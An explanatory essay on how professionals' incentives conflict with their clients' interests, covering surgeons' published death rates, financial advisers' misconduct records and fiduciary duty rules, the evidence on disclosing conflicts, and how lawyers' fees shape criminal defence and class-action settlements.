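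Advisers may also avoid honest advice that could make them look stupid. Wolitzky describes a model by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein in which smart financial advisers receive better information than mediocre ones. If everybody thinks investment A is probably better than B, smart advisers will recommend A more often than mediocre ones. An adviser whose information favours B therefore has a reason to recommend A, to look smart.

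### Publishing surgeons' death rates

Reputation seems likely to work well in heart bypass surgery, because everyone can tell whether the patient died. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for the operation, adjusted for how sick the patients were.

The adjustment can't capture everything a surgeon sees. Suppose two patients both have an official risk of 3 per cent, but the surgeon can tell that the real risk is 1 per cent for one and 8 per cent for the other. She improves her score by operating on the first and turning away the second, even if the second would be more likely to die without surgery.

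David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite (2003) found evidence of this behaviour. After the report cards came out, bypass surgery in the two states shifted towards healthier patients. Patients also became better matched to hospitals, but overall costs rose and sicker patients did worse. The study covers only the first few years, and hospitals and patients may have learned to use the figures better since.

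A death rate also doesn't show whether patients needed the operation. Healthy people usually survive unnecessary surgery, so operating on them makes a surgeon look good.

Jonathan Kolstad (2013) found a more encouraging effect in Pennsylvania, where the report cards showed surgeons for the first time how they compared with their colleagues. Surgeons' response to this information was about four times as large as their response to the prospect of gaining or losing patients. Apparently many surgeons wanted to be good at their job and hadn't known how well they were doing. Published results are therefore useful even when few patients read them, but this effect only helps with problems that surgeons don't already know about.

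### Financial advisers with a record

American financial advisers have unusually public records. Anyone can look up an adviser's past customer disputes and penalties online for free. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used these records to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015.

About 7 per cent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, which included regulatory and criminal offences and disputes resolved in the customer's favour. That figure covers only misconduct that somebody noticed and pursued, so it leaves out clients who never realised they had bought a bad fund. The median settlement was $40,000. Between a quarter and a third of the advisers with a record had offended more than once, and past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. A client could have avoided much of the risk by looking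 up the adviser's name.

Employers do punish misconduct, as figures from Egan and colleagues show:

| | No misconduct that year | Misconduct that year |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed with the firm | 81% | 52% |
| Left the firm | 19% | 48% |
| Share of leavers who joined another firm within a year | 52% | 44% |

Advisers who left their firms after misconduct found a new one 44 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those who left with no misconduct. The small gap makes the 44 per cent weak evidence that the industry doesn't care, though people often quote it that way. The table implies that about 73 per cent of advisers were still with a firm in the industry a year or so after misconduct, compared with about 91 per cent of the others. Advisers who found new jobs after misconduct also tended to move to firms that paid less.

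According to Egan and colleagues, financial advisers with a record of misconduct moved to firms that already employed more such advisers and were less likely to fire anyone for new misconduct. At some large firms more than one adviser in seven had a record, while at USAA Financial Advisors about one in thirty-six did. Freidson saw something similar among doctors, who stopped sending patients to a bad colleague but left him free to treat other patients.

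Egan and colleagues think such firms survive because some customers don't know the records exist or can't interpret them. Misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary investors, and in counties with more elderly people and lower levels of education. In counties with below-average income and education, 1.07 per cent of advisers committed misconduct in a typical year, compared with 0.90 per cent elsewhere. The difference is fairly small and doesn't prove that advisers targeted these customers. But clients who know less are less likely to notice misconduct and complain, so the real difference may be larger.

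## Does a duty of loyalty change financial advice?

A legal duty of loyalty probably improves financial advice, mainly by making the worst products less attractive for advisers to sell. It does much less for clients whose advisers sincerely believe in expensive funds. Making advisers disclose their conflicts of interest is a cheaper remedy, but it often achieves little, and in some experiments it made the advice worse.

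Disloyal advice rarely shows up in misconduct records. In the years that Egan, Matvos and Seru studied, an American broker could sell clients overpriced funds for a whole career and keep a clean record, because the rules required only that the funds suit the clients.

### Two funds and one commission

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully in the client's interest. Loyalty means an adviser may not put his own interests ahead of the client's, for example by hiding a better fund to earn a commission. Care means he must do the work a competent adviser would do, such as finding out what the client needs and comparing the products on offer. An adviser who never looks for a better fund is careless even if he gains nothing by it. The suitability standard is weaker, because a recommended investment only has to fit the client and needn't be the best available.

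Suppose a 45-year-old client has $100,000 to invest until she retires in 20 years, and her adviser is choosing between two funds that hold nearly the same shares. Both earn 6.2 per cent a year before costs. The cheaper fund pays the adviser nothing, while the more expensive one pays him 0.5 per cent of her balance every year.

| | Cheaper fund | Dearer fund |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost to the client | 0.2% | 1.2% |
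| Yearly growth after costs | 6% | 5% |
| Value after 20 years | $320,714 | $265,330 |
| Total paid to the adviser | Nothing | About $16,500 |

The more expensive fund leaves the client with $55,384 (about 17 per cent) less than the cheaper one would have. The adviser receives less than a third of that difference.

Both funds suit a 45-year-old who is saving for retirement, so an adviser under a suitability standard may recommend either. A fiduciary would need a reason for his choice that concerns the client, and here he has none. The client is unlikely to notice anything wrong, because she sees only that her money has more than doubled.

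A fiduciary duty doesn't always rule out commissions. Under the main American law on investment advisers, an adviser can usually keep a conflict of interest if he explains it fully and the client agrees. How well the duty protects clients therefore depends partly on how well disclosure works.

### Which American advisers owe the duty?

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people who charge for investment advice, but not brokers who give advice only as part of selling investments and charge nothing extra for it.

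The Act doesn't mention a fiduciary duty, but the Supreme Court found one in it in *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963). The bureau published an investment newsletter with about 5,000 subscribers. Six times in 1960 it bought shares, recommended them to subscribers as long-term investments, and then sold its own at a profit when the price rose. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, asked the courts to make the bureau disclose this practice. Lower courts refused because the SEC hadn't shown that the bureau meant to harm its subscribers or that they had lost money. The Supreme Court ruled that the SEC didn't need to show either. The justices reasoned that a financial stake in his recommendations might sway an adviser without his realising it, and that subscribers should be able to judge his motives.

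Brokers stayed under the suitability standard. Retirement savings, however, come under a separate pension law from 1974, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act. It is stricter than the Advisers Act, because a fiduciary generally can't take commissions for his advice unless the Department of Labor exempts him. A lot of money therefore depends on who counts as a fiduciary. Under the test that the Department adopted in 1975, an adviser must meet five conditions:

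- He recommends investments or says what they are worth.
- He does this regularly.
- He and the client have a mutual understanding about the advice.
- They expect it to be a primary basis for investment decisions.
- He fits it to the particular needs of the retirement plan.

The word "regularly" excludes some of the most important advice savers get. American workers who change jobs or retire often move all the money in their employer's retirement plan, or 401(k), into an individual retirement account. A broker who recommends this at a single meeting isn't advising regularly. If the client's $100,000 came from her old employer's plan, the broker who moved it into the more expensive fund would probably not be a fiduciary under pension law.

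The Department of Labor has tried three times since 2010 to redefine who is a fiduciary, according to Groom Law Group (2026), an employee benefits law firm. The Obama administration completed a rule in 2016 that covered one-off recommendations, but the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck it down in 2018. The majority held that Congress meant the duty to apply to relationships of trust and confidence, and that ordinary selling does not create such a relationship.

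The SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest the following year. Brokers must now act in an ordinary customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, and must not put their own interests first. They must consider costs, so a broker would struggle to defend recommending the more expensive of two nearly identical funds. But brokers can still earn commissions, and usually have no duty to monitor the investment after the sale. A best-interest standard is therefore stricter than suitability and somewhat looser than a full fiduciary duty. Some annuities fall outside the SEC's authority, but all 50 states have adopted best-interest standards for annuity sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* (2026).

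In 2020 the first Trump administration tried a smaller change. It kept the 1975 test but argued that advice to move a pension could count as regular if it began a lasting relationship. Two courts held that this interpretation didn't fit the test.

The Biden administration then issued the Retirement Security Rule in April 2024, which again covered one-off advice. Insurers and other firms sued, and two federal district courts in Texas suspended the rule that July, before it took effect. The Fifth Circuit dismissed the appeal on 28 November 2025 without striking down the rule. The two district courts struck it down in March 2026, the Eastern District of Texas on the 12th and the Northern District on the 17th. The Department's page on the *Retirement Security Rule* lists both cases.

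On 18 March the Department of Labor (2026) restored the 1975 test and said it had no current plans for another rule. After 16 years of argument, brokers who give one-off pension advice still usually owe no fiduciary duty under pension law, although Regulation Best Interest now applies to most such advice about securities.

### What each side fears

Reformers argue that conflicts of interest are expensive and that savers can't see the cost. *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018), by the behavioural-science non-profit ideas42, estimated that conflicts cost Americans $17 billion a year and lower the average client's returns by about one percentage point. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers had reached the same figures in 2015 by applying a one-point loss, the same as in the example of the two funds, to about $1.7 trillion of retirement savings. But savers would gain the $17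 billion only if advisers without conflicts gave good advice, which is far from certain.

Opponents make a legal argument and a practical one. The legal argument is that a salesperson is not a trusted adviser. Daniel Aronowitz, who oversees pensions at the Labor Department, said the 2024 rule wrongly covered brokers and insurance agents who had no relationship of trust and confidence with their customers. He may be right about what Congress meant in 1974, but that doesn't help a saver who trusts her broker anyway.

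The practical argument against a stricter duty is that small savers would lose their advisers. Insurers argued that the added liability would make one-off transactions more expensive, Bloomberg Government reported. The median client in Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero's Canadian data had investments of 23,500 Canadian dollars. An adviser who earns 1 per cent a year on that collects $235. If the duty added $300 a year in paperwork and legal risk for each client, he would lose money on that client and probably drop her. He would hardly notice the same cost for a client with $500,000, who brings in $5,000 a year.

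Whether a small saver is worse off without an adviser depends on what she does next. She might buy a cheap index fund, which holds a whole market, and end up much better off. She might also leave her money in a bank account for 20 years, or move it into whichever fund did best last year. Linnainmaa and colleagues noted that unadvised investors make many of the mistakes the researchers found among advisers, though without paying for advice. The fear that small savers would lose access to advice is therefore reasonable, but it assumes that the advice is worth having.

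### What happened to annuity sales

Annuities are a good place to look for the effect of a fiduciary duty, because they are complicated and often carry large commissions. A variable annuity is a contract with an insurer that puts the saver's money into investment funds, often with a guarantee such as a minimum income in retirement. Insurers typically pay brokers more for selling expensive annuities.

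Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) estimated in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* that sales of variable annuities were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. In the simple model of doctors' decisions, this would correspond roughly to an α of a quarter, meaning that the expert gives a benefit to the client a quarter of the weight of an equal benefit to themselves.

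They then looked at sales after the Labor Department proposed its Obama-era rule in April 2015. Between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016, sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52 per cent. InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities* adds that sales of all variable annuities fell by only 19 per cent over the same period, from $32 billion to $26 billion. The rule wasn't final yet, so the prospect of it seems to have been enough to reduce sales. A weak stock market could explain a general fall, but it doesn't easily explain why sales of the expensive products fell so much more.

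These figures support the reformers but don't settle the question about access, because some of the savers behind the missing $6 billion may have bought something better and others nothing at all.

*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) examines how a fiduciary duty changes advice by comparing records of individual annuity sales across states. State courts differ on whether brokers owe their clients this duty, so two brokers can sell the same insurer's products under different obligations. The sales were of deferred annuities, which start paying out some time after purchase.

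A duty of loyalty could change financial advice in two ways. It may raise a firm's fixed costs, such as compliance staff and insurance, whatever advice the firm gives. Some firms then leave the market, which improves the average quality of advice only if the worse firms leave. Or it may make bad advice itself more expensive, because clients who receive it can sue. Bhattacharya and colleagues found both effects, so critics are right that the duty burdens even firms that advise well. But in their simulations, advice kept improving as the duty became stricter, which wouldn't necessarily happen if the duty only raised fixed costs.

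The simulations go beyond what the states have tried, so they are weaker evidence than the sales records. Both studies also concern annuities, and the duty may matter less for ordinary funds, where commissions are often smaller and costs easier to compare.

### Advisers who follow their own bad advice

The annuity studies don't cover what the advisers believed. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained people with different portfolios to financial advisers. Some portfolios reflected mistakes that an adviser could profit from encouraging, such as buying whatever had recently gone up. Others, including a well-diversified set of cheap index funds, were bad for an adviser's income.

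A good adviser would have questioned the first kind of portfolio and left the index funds alone. Instead, the advisers encouraged clients to chase past returns, and they pushed expensive, actively managed funds even on clients who already had the index funds, so they can't have been simply going along with what those clients wanted. The visits show that the advice was bad and favoured the advisers' interests, but an adviser who sincerely believed in active management would have given much the same advice.

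Linnainmaa and colleagues compared the personal accounts of 3,276 Canadian advisers with those of 488,263 clients. The advisers had no fiduciary duty, but they had to deal with clients fairly, honestly and in good faith, and to recommend suitable investments. The advisers' own funds cost an average of 2.43 per cent a year, slightly more than the 2.36 per cent their clients paid. Allowing for the commissions advisers earned on their own purchases hardly changed the comparison.

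The researchers tested whether advisers bought expensive funds themselves just to persuade their clients. Clients couldn't see an adviser's portfolio unless he chose to show it to them. Advisers kept buying expensive, actively managed funds after they had left the industry and had no clients to persuade. The average adviser would have earned more by copying his clients' portfolios.

Experts who know better than their clients usually make different choices for themselves. Linnainmaa and colleagues mention a study by Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson in which estate agents left their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and sold them for more. In another study, pharmacists were less likely to buy well-known brands than cheaper equivalents. The Canadian advisers behaved much more like people who believed their own advice than like these experts.

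A duty of loyalty can do little to improve such an adviser's advice, because he already recommends what he would buy for himself. In the example of the two funds, he would pick the more expensive one for his own pension too. A duty of care might help if it required him to know the evidence on fees. But if courts judge him by his colleagues' standards, as they do doctors, he won't be liable as long as most of his colleagues share his belief.

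Clients whose advisers had the worst-performing personal portfolios earned returns 1.6 percentage points lower than clients whose advisers had the best. That gap is larger than the one point reformers hope to recover by removing conflicts of interest. Luck may account for some of it, because advisers and their clients often held the same funds.

Linnainmaa and colleagues did not conclude that conflicts are harmless. Advisers elsewhere may be more cynical, and some firms may hire advisers because they believe expensive products are best. The two Canadian firms probably didn't, because their advisers were more like franchisees than employees and went through little selection. The annuity figures also suggest that conflicts matter a good deal. If every broker had sincerely thought the expensive products were best, a rule about conflicts shouldn't have halved sales of them, unless firms stopped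 offering them.

### Why telling the client can backfire

Disclosure is popular because it costs little and doesn't ban any practice. In theory, clients will trust a recommendation less if they know their adviser earns a commission, so advisers who want their clients' trust will avoid commissions.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, used jars of coins to test how conflicts of interest, and disclosing them, affect advice. Some participants guessed how much money a jar contained and earned more the closer they came. Others got a better look at the jar and sent them advice. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. Only some of the guessers whose advisers had this conflict knew about it.

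When the conflict was disclosed, advisers exaggerated more. The guessers allowed for this, but not enough, so they earned less than they would have without the disclosure, and the advisers earned more. For example, suppose a jar holds $15. If the conflict is hidden, the adviser says $20, and the guesser subtracts $3 and guesses $17. If it is disclosed, the adviser says $25, and the guesser subtracts $6 and guesses $19, which is $4 too high instead of $2.

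*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes two reasons advisers may give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. Some exaggerate because they expect clients to discount what they say. Others feel less obliged to hold back once the client has been warned, an effect called moral licensing. In a follow-up experiment, people judged misleading advice to be less unethical if a disclosure came first.

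Clients have their own difficulties with disclosure. They tend to stay close to the first number they hear, even when they know it is unreliable. Most also have no idea how much a given commission distorts advice, so they can't tell how much to discount the advice. And some find it harder to refuse advice once the adviser has disclosed an interest. Loewenstein and colleagues had advisers recommend one of two dice, each with its own list of prizes. One die had more than twice the expected value of the other, and about 92 per cent of people in a pilot test preferred it. Some advisers gained only if the other person chose the worse die. When these advisers recommended it, 52 per cent of people followed the advice if the adviser's interest was not mentioned, compared with 81 per cent if it was disclosed.

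People whose adviser told them about a conflict of interest trusted the advice less and liked their choice less, but they felt uncomfortable turning the advice down. Refusing would have suggested that the adviser was corrupt, or that they were unwilling to do him a favour. A patient whose surgeon mentions a financial interest in an implant may feel the same. People were much less likely to take the bad advice if they learned of the conflict from someone else without the adviser knowing, could choose in private, or had time to think first.

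### What later experiments found

Some later experiments found benefits from disclosing conflicts of interest. Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when clients got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found the same when clients could punish bad advice. Sunita Sah found that disclosure could remind advisers of a professional norm to put clients first, as in medicine.

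Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, replied that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to identify. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a narrow range that was certain to contain the true value, so an adviser who went outside it was plainly lying, and feedback often revealed this. In Church and Kuang's experiment, a bad adviser was certain to be penalized if the client asked for it. A saver whose fund does badly can't tell whether the adviser was biased or the market fell. Cain has an interest in defending his own earlier results, but Church and Kuang conceded this point about their penalties.

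In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy tested how reputation affects advisers who can always deny having lied. Advisers estimated the value of two jars from photographs. They earned 75 cents whenever a client chose them, plus 50 cents if the client then picked a particular jar. Clients rated advisers from one to five stars, and later clients could see the average. The advisers' estimates systematically favoured the jar that earned them the bonus only when this conflict of interest was disclosed. Deck and Tracy concluded that reputation may control conflicts better than disclosure does. However, the experiment had only 72 participants, and clients learned the exact value of the jar they chose and the approximate value of the other. Savers rarely find out that much about a fund they didn't buy.

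The evidence that disclosing a conflict of interest can encourage biased advice is stronger than the evidence that it usually leaves clients worse off. When a researcher repeated a version of the original experiment with house prices instead of coins, advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict, but there was little or no sign that their clients' estimates got worse.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. In one study in Deck and Tracy's review, patients who learned of their doctors' ties to industry were no less likely to trust the doctor or keep an appointment. After Massachusetts passed a disclosure law, doctors there prescribed fewer branded drugs in several classes, but also fewer generics. The federal Physician Payments Sunshine Act, passed in 2010, had little effect on average payments from drug companies, but the companies paid larger sums to fewer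 doctors.

Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid conflicts of interest. Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* found in three experiments that disclosure could then help, because advisers turned down conflicts so they would have none to disclose. An independent adviser can do this by charging clients a fee instead of taking commissions, but a broker whose employer pays only by commission would have to change jobs.

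## How do lawyers' fees set their interests against their clients'?

Lawyers charge their clients fees instead of taking commissions, but every common type of fee still gives them a reason to act against their clients' interests. Hourly pay rewards unnecessary work, while fixed and contingency fees reward stopping too early. The conflict is worst in class actions, where a few lawyers may represent millions of people who have almost no reason to monitor them.

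### Three ways to pay for one lawsuit

Suppose a company offers $300,000 to settle a client's claim. His lawyer thinks another $60,000 worth of her time could raise the expected award to $420,000. The extra work would add $120,000 and cost $60,000, so he and his lawyer would together be better off if she did it.

A lawyer on a one-third contingency fee keeps a third of whatever the client recovers and gets nothing if the client loses. Suppose the client is offered $300,000 to settle but can expect to recover $420,000 by continuing the case. Continuing would raise the client's expected share from $200,000 to $280,000. It would raise the lawyer's expected fee from $100,000 to $140,000, but it would also take $60,000 worth of the lawyer's time. The lawyer would be $20,000 worse off overall, and so has a reason to tell the client to settle.

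| Fee | Client's gain if she continues | Lawyer's gain if she continues |
|---|---|---|
| One third of the award | $80,000 | −$20,000 |
| Fixed fee for the whole case | $120,000 | −$60,000 |
| Hourly rate | $60,000 | Nothing if she has other paying work, up to $60,000 if she doesn't |

Hourly billing serves the client in this example only because the extra work adds more to the award than it costs. If the work raised the award by just $30,000, a client paying $60,000 for it by the hour would lose $30,000, while a lawyer with a quiet month ahead could still earn the $60,000. The Zurich dentists with empty appointment books were in a similar position. An hourly lawyer can also bill for time she never worked.

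A contingency fee distorts what the client wants too. With a one-third fee, the lawyer gains from extra work only if it raises the recovery by more than three times what the work costs her. The client doesn't pay for her time, so he would like her to do $60,000 of work even if it added only $1,000. But contingency fees also let people without money sue, and they give lawyers a good reason to turn down hopeless cases.

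A client who settles on bad advice is unlikely to notice, let alone complain to the bar or sue for malpractice.

### Murder cases in Philadelphia

Comparing the results of lawyers who are paid differently is usually misleading, because clients with money or strong cases tend to end up with different lawyers from everyone else. A rule in Philadelphia largely removed this problem for murder cases. About 95 per cent of murder defendants there couldn't afford a lawyer. From April 1993, every fifth one of these defendants went to the Defender Association, a non-profit with salaried public defenders, and judges appointed private lawyers for the other four.

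The private lawyers got a flat $1,333 for preparing a case that ended before trial, or $2,000 for one that went to trial, plus up to $400 for each day in court. Five full days in court therefore paid as much as all the preparation for a trial. In federal murder cases where prosecutors could have sought the death penalty but had no authorisation to do so, lawyers spent a median of 436 hours. A Philadelphia lawyer who spent that long preparing for trial would have earned less than $5 an hour for the preparation.

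In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, Anderson and Heaton (2012) compared defendants first assigned a private lawyer with those first assigned a public defender, using 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. About 80 per cent of each group were convicted of at least one offence, but 26.2 per cent of the private lawyer group received life sentences, compared with 19.5 per cent of the public defender group.

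This comparison understates the effect. Many defendants changed lawyers early on, often because the public defenders had a conflict of interest, so the initial assignment raised a defendant's chance of being represented by a public defender by only 44 percentage points. Dividing the 6.7-point difference in life sentences by 0.44 gives an effect of about 15 points. After adjusting for age, criminal record and other differences, Anderson and Heaton estimated 16 points, a reduction of 62 per cent. They also estimated that public defenders reduced expected time in prison by 2.6 years (24 per cent). Their estimate that murder convictions fell by 19 per cent is less certain, because without the adjustments the effect was about half as large and not statistically significant.

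Clients of public defenders were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty than clients of private lawyers. Anderson and Heaton think public defenders persuaded clients to plead guilty to lesser charges, while private lawyers took more cases to trial without winning many more acquittals. This fits the private lawyers' fee schedule, which paid for days in court but not for extra preparation.

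Public defenders and private lawyers differed in more than pay. Public defenders worked in pairs, with investigators and their own budget for expert witnesses, while private lawyers had to ask a judge for the money. Private lawyers also depended on judges for their next appointment, and several people told the researchers that judges with crowded schedules preferred lawyers who didn't take up much time. The study is strong evidence that the type of lawyer can determine whether a defendant ever leaves prison, but weaker evidence about the effect of flat fees.

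### From hourly pay to flat fees

A change in North Carolina better isolates the effect of how lawyers are paid. In 2017, six counties began paying private lawyers who defended poor clients a flat fee per case instead of an hourly rate. Officials based the fees on lawyers' past hours, so that average pay would stay about the same. *Flat Fee Compensation, Lawyer Incentives, and Case Outcomes in Indigent Criminal Defense* (Lee, 2021) compared these counties with others that kept hourly pay. Under flat fees, defendants were 11 per cent more likely to be convicted and 37 per cent more likely to go to jail or prison, mainly because more of them pleaded guilty. Lawyers reported working 11 per cent fewer hours and were 36 per cent more likely to close a case on the day they first met the client.

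Lawyers on a flat fee have less reason to record every hour, which may exaggerate the fall in hours but can't explain the extra convictions. The size of the harm is still uncertain. Schwall (2017) found that lawyers reported 48 per cent fewer hours after South Carolina made a similar change, but according to Lee, Schwall found no effect on defendants' outcomes.

*Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?* (Agan, Freedman and Owens, 2021) used records from one large Texas jurisdiction and found that the same lawyers got worse results for clients the court assigned to them than for clients who hired them. It also found that the tendency of assigned work to attract bad lawyers was a smaller part of the problem.

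Guilty pleas were associated with shorter sentences in Philadelphia but with more people in jail in North Carolina. A defendant hears the same advice whether a lawyer recommends a plea after months of preparation or because she wants to close the file.

Some governments have started to restrict flat fees. From 2028, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 690* (2026) will bar counties and courts from agreeing to flat-fee contracts for cases that could end in a death sentence or life without parole. Flat fees will remain legal for less serious charges, but the law requires every defence contract to give lawyers enough time and money to do the work competently.

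### Clients with 25 cents at stake

In a class action, one lawsuit can settle the claims of everyone in the same position, including people who have never heard of it. In a recent American case, users accused Google of storing their location after they had switched off a setting called Location History. The class had about 247.7 million members, and Google agreed to pay $62 million, or 25 cents each before costs. If one member spent time checking the lawyers' work, almost all of the benefit would go to other members.

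*The Plaintiffs' Attorney's Role in Class Action and Derivative Litigation* (Macey and Miller, 1997; first published 1991) contrasts class actions and derivative suits with ordinary lawsuits, where the client has substantial influence over the lawyer. A class lawyer works more like an entrepreneur. She often finds the case herself, pays its costs and decides when to settle. *Understanding the Plaintiff's Attorney* (Coffee, 1986) is an earlier, influential economic analysis of the same kind of lawyer.

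In a class action, a few named plaintiffs formally represent the other members, but they rarely have enough at stake to supervise the lawyers either. They may also have a reason to favor higher legal fees. *The Indictment of the Milberg Weiss Law Firm* (Dorf, 2006) describes charges that a leading class action firm secretly gave named plaintiffs a share of its fees. Several of the firm's partners later pleaded guilty.

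### Good for the lawyers, bad for the members

A defendant cares much more about the total cost of a settlement than about who gets the money. Suppose a company expects to pay $30 million to end a class action, with $22.5 million going to the class members and $7.5 million to their lawyer. It could instead offer $13 million to the members and $12 million to the lawyer. The company saves $5 million, the lawyer gains $4.5 million, and the members lose $9.5 million.

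The company can make this trade without anyone proposing a bribe, by promising not to challenge the lawyer's fee request, an arrangement that lawyers call "clear sailing". The Third Circuit's *Gelis v. BMW of North America, LLC* (2026) cites the danger of such trades as a reason for courts to look closely at fees, even when the defendant pays them separately.

Defendants can sometimes choose their opponent as well. Several law firms often sue over the same wrongdoing, and the first settlement a court approves can end the members' claims in all the suits. The defendant can therefore negotiate with whichever firm will accept the least, a practice Coffee later named a "reverse auction". A firm that holds out for the full value of the claim risks losing its whole fee to a rival that settles for less.

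Outsiders can seldom prove that a particular settlement came about this way. Law360's *Objectors Sink $148M Lincoln National Class Deal At 2nd Circ* reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against a $147.5 million settlement with the insurer Lincoln National, after policyholders with parallel suits in other states objected. But the court's reason was that the judge shouldn't have certified the class, which doesn't show that the settlement amount was too low.

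Coupons can make a poor settlement look generous. Suppose a shop settles a lawsuit by giving a million customers a $50 coupon each, and 5 per cent of them use it. The customers' lawyer can call this a $50 million settlement and ask for a quarter of it, or $12.5 million. But the customers redeem only $2.5 million, and only by going back to the same shop.

The Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 moved many large class actions from state to federal courts, partly because lawyers had been choosing lenient state judges. It also requires judges to base any percentage fee for coupons on the value of the coupons that class members redeem. This rule removes the worst incentive, but some courts let lawyers claim payment for their hours instead, and some have accepted that gift cards aren't coupons.

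### What the lawyers get and how many members claim

Brian Fitzpatrick, a law professor, counted 688 class-action settlements that American federal judges approved in 2006 and 2007. They were worth about $33 billion, of which lawyers received about 15 per cent. The typical share was higher, around 25 per cent, because judges award smaller shares of very large settlements.

Recent fees follow the same pattern. Lawyers got $59 million of AT&T's $177 million data breach settlement, or a third, according to Law360's *AT&T Users' Attys Score $59M, $177M Data Breach Deal OK'd*. They got $101 million of the AI company Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, or about 7 per cent, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

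Class members often have to claim their share of a settlement, and most don't. *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, examined 149 consumer settlements. In the median case 9 per cent of members claimed, according to *Take Notice*, a summary by the law firm Carlton Fields. The average weighted by class size was 4 per cent, so larger classes tended to have lower rates. The median rate was 16 per cent when notice came in a mailed packet and 3 per cent when it came by email, LexBlog reports.

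Paperwork puts people off even more. A study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that claims fell by nearly 90 per cent when members had to send documents as proof, according to JD Supra's *FTC seeks information on class action*. Yet people usually cash a cheque they receive without having to ask. Public Citizen (2019), a consumer group, concluded that settlements should pay members automatically whenever possible. This is probably the simplest improvement available, but it works only if the defendant knows who the members are. Defendants also have a reason to resist it wherever they would otherwise keep the unclaimed money.

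### Why the judge knows so little

Under Rule 23 of the American federal court rules, a class settlement binds members only if a judge finds it "fair, reasonable, and adequate" after a hearing. Judges normally rely on each side to expose the weaknesses in the other's case, but at this hearing both sides want the settlement approved. The defendant wants to end the case and the class lawyer wants her fee, so neither will point out, for example, an internal email that made the claim worth twice as much. The judge hasn't heard the evidence at a trial, and refusing the settlement may mean having to hold one.

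A fee dispute in a lawsuit against BMW shows how much it helps to have someone oppose the lawyers' request. Car owners had sued over defective timing chains and reached a settlement worth $27 million, according to Mealey's *3rd Circuit Denies Rehearing After Vacating $3.7M Fee Award* (2026). BMW agreed to pay the owners' lawyers separately. They could ask for up to $3.7 million, but BMW kept the right to oppose anything above $1.5 million.

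The trial judge multiplied the lawyers' 2,713 hours by an average rate of $716, to get $1.9 million. She multiplied this by 1.94 to reflect factors such as skill and risk, and awarded $3.7 million. BMW appealed, and the Third Circuit sent the case back because the lawyers' records were three one-page summaries. The lawyers returned with detailed records, more hours and a higher rate. This time the judge used a multiplier of 1.75 and again awarded $3.7 million. In June 2026 the Third Circuit rejected that award too.

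Both appeals happened because BMW objected to the fee. If BMW had agreed not to contest it, the fee would probably have stood unless a class member had challenged it.

Judges sometimes cut fees on their own. In October 2026 one awarded lawyers 30 per cent of Estée Lauder's $210 million settlement with investors instead of the 32 per cent they wanted, according to EconoTimes' *Judge Awards $63 Million in Fees From Estée Lauder Investor Settlement* (2026). Neilson's *Plaintiff firm loses bid to recover millions in class action fees* (2026) reports that an Australian law firm failed to reverse a cut of several million dollars to its fees from an $87 million settlement. But a judge can much more easily see that a fee is high than that a settlement is low. The judge can compare the fee percentage with those in other cases, while the value of the class members' claim depends on evidence that may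 never have come out.

### Hours or a percentage?

The trial judge calculated the BMW award by the lodestar method, multiplying a reasonable number of hours by a reasonable rate. This method has the same fault as hourly pay. The judge thought some of the hours seemed high but still approved all of them. The main alternative to the lodestar, a percentage of the settlement, has the same fault as a contingency fee, because it rewards a lawyer for settling while more work would still bring in more than it costs. Most federal appeals courts let judges choose between the two methods when the fee comes out of the members' fund.

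The lodestar also doesn't account for risk unless the judge adds a multiplier. A lawyer who wins half her cases, and earns her normal rate only when she wins, averages half that rate, so she would need a multiplier of 2 to make up the difference. The June ruling applied the Supreme Court's strict limits on multipliers to settlements like BMW's, in which the defendant agrees to pay the fee on top of what class members get. The ruling should prevent some overpayment, but it also makes risky cases less attractive to lawyers.

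Macey and Miller's more radical proposal, for some cases, was to auction the whole claim. The winning law firm would pay the members upfront and keep everything it recovered. In the example of the $300,000 offer, a firm that owned the claim would do the extra $60,000 of work because it would keep the whole $120,000. But bidders would know little about the claim before seeing the defendant's documents, so they might bid very low.

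### Large investors and objectors

A client with enough at stake might supervise the lawyer properly. Since 1995, American courts have presumed that the investor with the largest financial interest should lead a securities class action (Cox and Thomas, *Does the Plaintiff Matter?*, 2006). According to Choi, Fisch and Pritchard (2006), Congress expected large institutions to bargain for lower fees and to stop lawyers from settling for too little.

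This seems to have helped where such investors took part. Michael Perino found that cases led by public pension funds had larger settlements and lower fees, even after he tried to control for the funds' choosing bigger cases. But a consumer class whose members each have 25 cents at stake has no member comparable to a pension fund.

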